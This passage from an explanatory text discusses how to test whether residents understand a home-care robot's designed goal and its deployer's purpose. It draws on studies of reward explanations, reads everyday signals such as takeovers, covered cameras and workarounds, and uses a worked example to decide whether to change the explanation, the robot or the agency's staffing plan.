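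The 2021 paper contains no results, but *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports experiments that used a suite of such tests. When a reward had more features, people understood it less well and found the explanation more work. Telling them the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity. Grouping features into broader ideas was the next best approach and reduced the workload when there were many features. These results agree only partly with *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, in which 124 people learned about a program that played a strategy game. Their understanding improved significantly when they saw both a display of what the program attended to and a chart of the rewards it expected, but not when they saw only one of these. A chart of expected rewards for each move may be harder to use than a plain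 statement of priorities.

In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) tested four such measures with people and found that they reflected two kinds of agreement, one about the factors and their weights and the other about the behaviour that follows from them. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) found that the two do not always change together. They simplified rewards by grouping similar cases and measured how much accuracy each simplification lost. In both tasks, people knew less about the factors when more accuracy was lost. Their understanding of the resulting behaviour followed the same pattern in a navigation task but not in a task with more complicated pictures.

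A tester should ask people both what the robot is for and what it will do. A resident may repeat from the leaflet that the robot watches for falls but have no idea what it will do when a friend visits. Another may predict its behavior from experience but be unable to say what it is for. These tests cover only the robot's reward, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether someone knows that the agency bought the robot to save on night staff. The tester should ask about the deployer's purpose separately, with questions such as "What would the agency do if the robot made it safe to cut another night visit?"

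### Signs in ordinary use

People react to their robots every day, so their reactions can provide evidence between surveys. *No Free Checker* (2026), a review of ways to judge robots' behaviour, counts taking over from a robot as one form of human verdict. It describes human verdicts as the closest to a task's real purpose, though costly to collect. The agency can record takeovers at home at little cost, but the records don't explain why people took over.

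| Sign | When it suggests a belief about intent | Could it also come from doubts about ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers in particular situations | They cluster where interests conflict, such as undressing or private conversations | Yes, especially if those situations are also difficult for the robot |
| A covered camera | She covers it only at certain times or with certain visitors | Rarely, since covering it makes the robot less able |
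| Surprise | She expected a different aim | Yes, if she expected the robot to be more or less skilful |
| Workarounds | She hides something from the robot or distracts it | Yes, if she carries a second alarm or moves the furniture |
| A complaint that names a motive | She says who benefits and how | Less often, though "it wants to trip me up" may only mean that it is clumsy |

Takeovers are easiest to interpret when the situations being compared are equally difficult for the robot. Suppose the woman stops the robot 9 of the 12 times it approaches the bathroom, but only 6 of 120 other times. She may not want it to film her, or she may have seen it get stuck in the narrow doorway. If the kitchen door is just as narrow and she lets the robot through, privacy is the better explanation.

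A covered camera shows that a user doesn't want the robot to see something, but not that she has misunderstood the robot. She could know that the recordings go only to the alarm centre and still object to strangers there seeing her undressed.

Surprise is worth recording soon after the event. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) surveyed people about household robots, asking them to rate their surprise at a robot's behaviour from 1 to 5 and say whether they wanted an explanation. A test of perceived intent should add a third question about what they had expected and why. "I thought it would leave us alone" suggests a belief about the robot's aim, while "I didn't know it could open doors" suggests one about its ability.

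Some workarounds show that a person understands what the robot is doing. If the woman asks her friend to walk into the hall whenever she wants the robot out of the room, she has worked out that it follows whoever moves. She understands its pursued goal better than someone who relies on the leaflet.

All these signs appear only when someone is bothered. The daughter trusts the leaflet, so she won't cover the camera, take over or complain, even if the agency is using the robot in a way she would reject. A month without these signs is therefore poor evidence that people understand the robot, and the agency has to survey contented users as well as suspicious ones.

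### Deciding what to change

What the agency or the maker should do depends on who is wrong and about what:

| Finding | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| People are wrong about a sound goal | Residents think recordings go to the insurer, but no recordings do | The communication |
| People are right that the robot departs from its designed goal | "It follows whoever walks about" | The robot |
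| People are right about a deployer's purpose and reject it | "They put it here so they can send fewer carers" | The purpose, or people's freedom to refuse the robot |
| People think too well of the robot or its owner | The daughter doesn't know about the staffing | The disclosure, even if trust falls |
| People are right about the goal but doubt the robot's ability | "It means to call, but it won't see me behind the table" | The robot's ability, or the evidence for it |

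One robot can need several of these changes at once. The home-care robot follows visitors, so the maker has to fix it. Residents who think it does this for the insurer also need an explanation. If the maker only gave the explanation, residents would believe the robot detects falls reliably while it was still following visitors.

Research on robots that learn from people offers some help with correcting a robot's goal. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tests whether people give better corrective demonstrations when the robot tells them which part of its goal is unclear, such as keeping a mug away from a laptop. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people adjusted a reward with the help of a score that Muslimani and colleagues developed. Programs trained on these rewards reached a landing pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for programs trained on rewards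 that people adjusted without the score. Both approaches help only if the people making the corrections want what the designed goal was meant to achieve.

After giving residents an explanation, the agency should test their beliefs again with cases that the explanation didn't mention. If residents read in a leaflet that "the robot leaves when you have visitors", even those who still think the robot is spying would predict that it leaves, and the 90% rate in the survey calculation would no longer hold.

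Suppose the maker has fixed the robot, the agency has explained it, and residents answer a new case for which the old rates hold. Twenty of the 40 residents switch from the answer that fits monitoring to the one that fits fall detection, and two switch the other way. The estimated share who believe the robot is meant for monitoring has fallen by about 56 percentage points, with a 95% range of 33 to 79. This would be good evidence that many residents had changed their minds, but it would not show whether the repair or the explanation was responsible.

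Disagreement about a purpose is harder to recognise, because an organisation can always say that its critics have misunderstood. The agency may consider its staffing plan sound, but residents bear the risk of a night without a carer, so the agency can't decide alone which goals are sound. A fairer test is to tell residents about the plan, check that they can predict what the agency would do under it, and only then ask whether they accept it. If 36 of the 40 predict correctly and 22 of those 36 still object, explaining the plan more clearly won't resolve those 22 objections. The agency can instead bring back some of the night visits, offer an alarm without a camera or let residents send the robot back.
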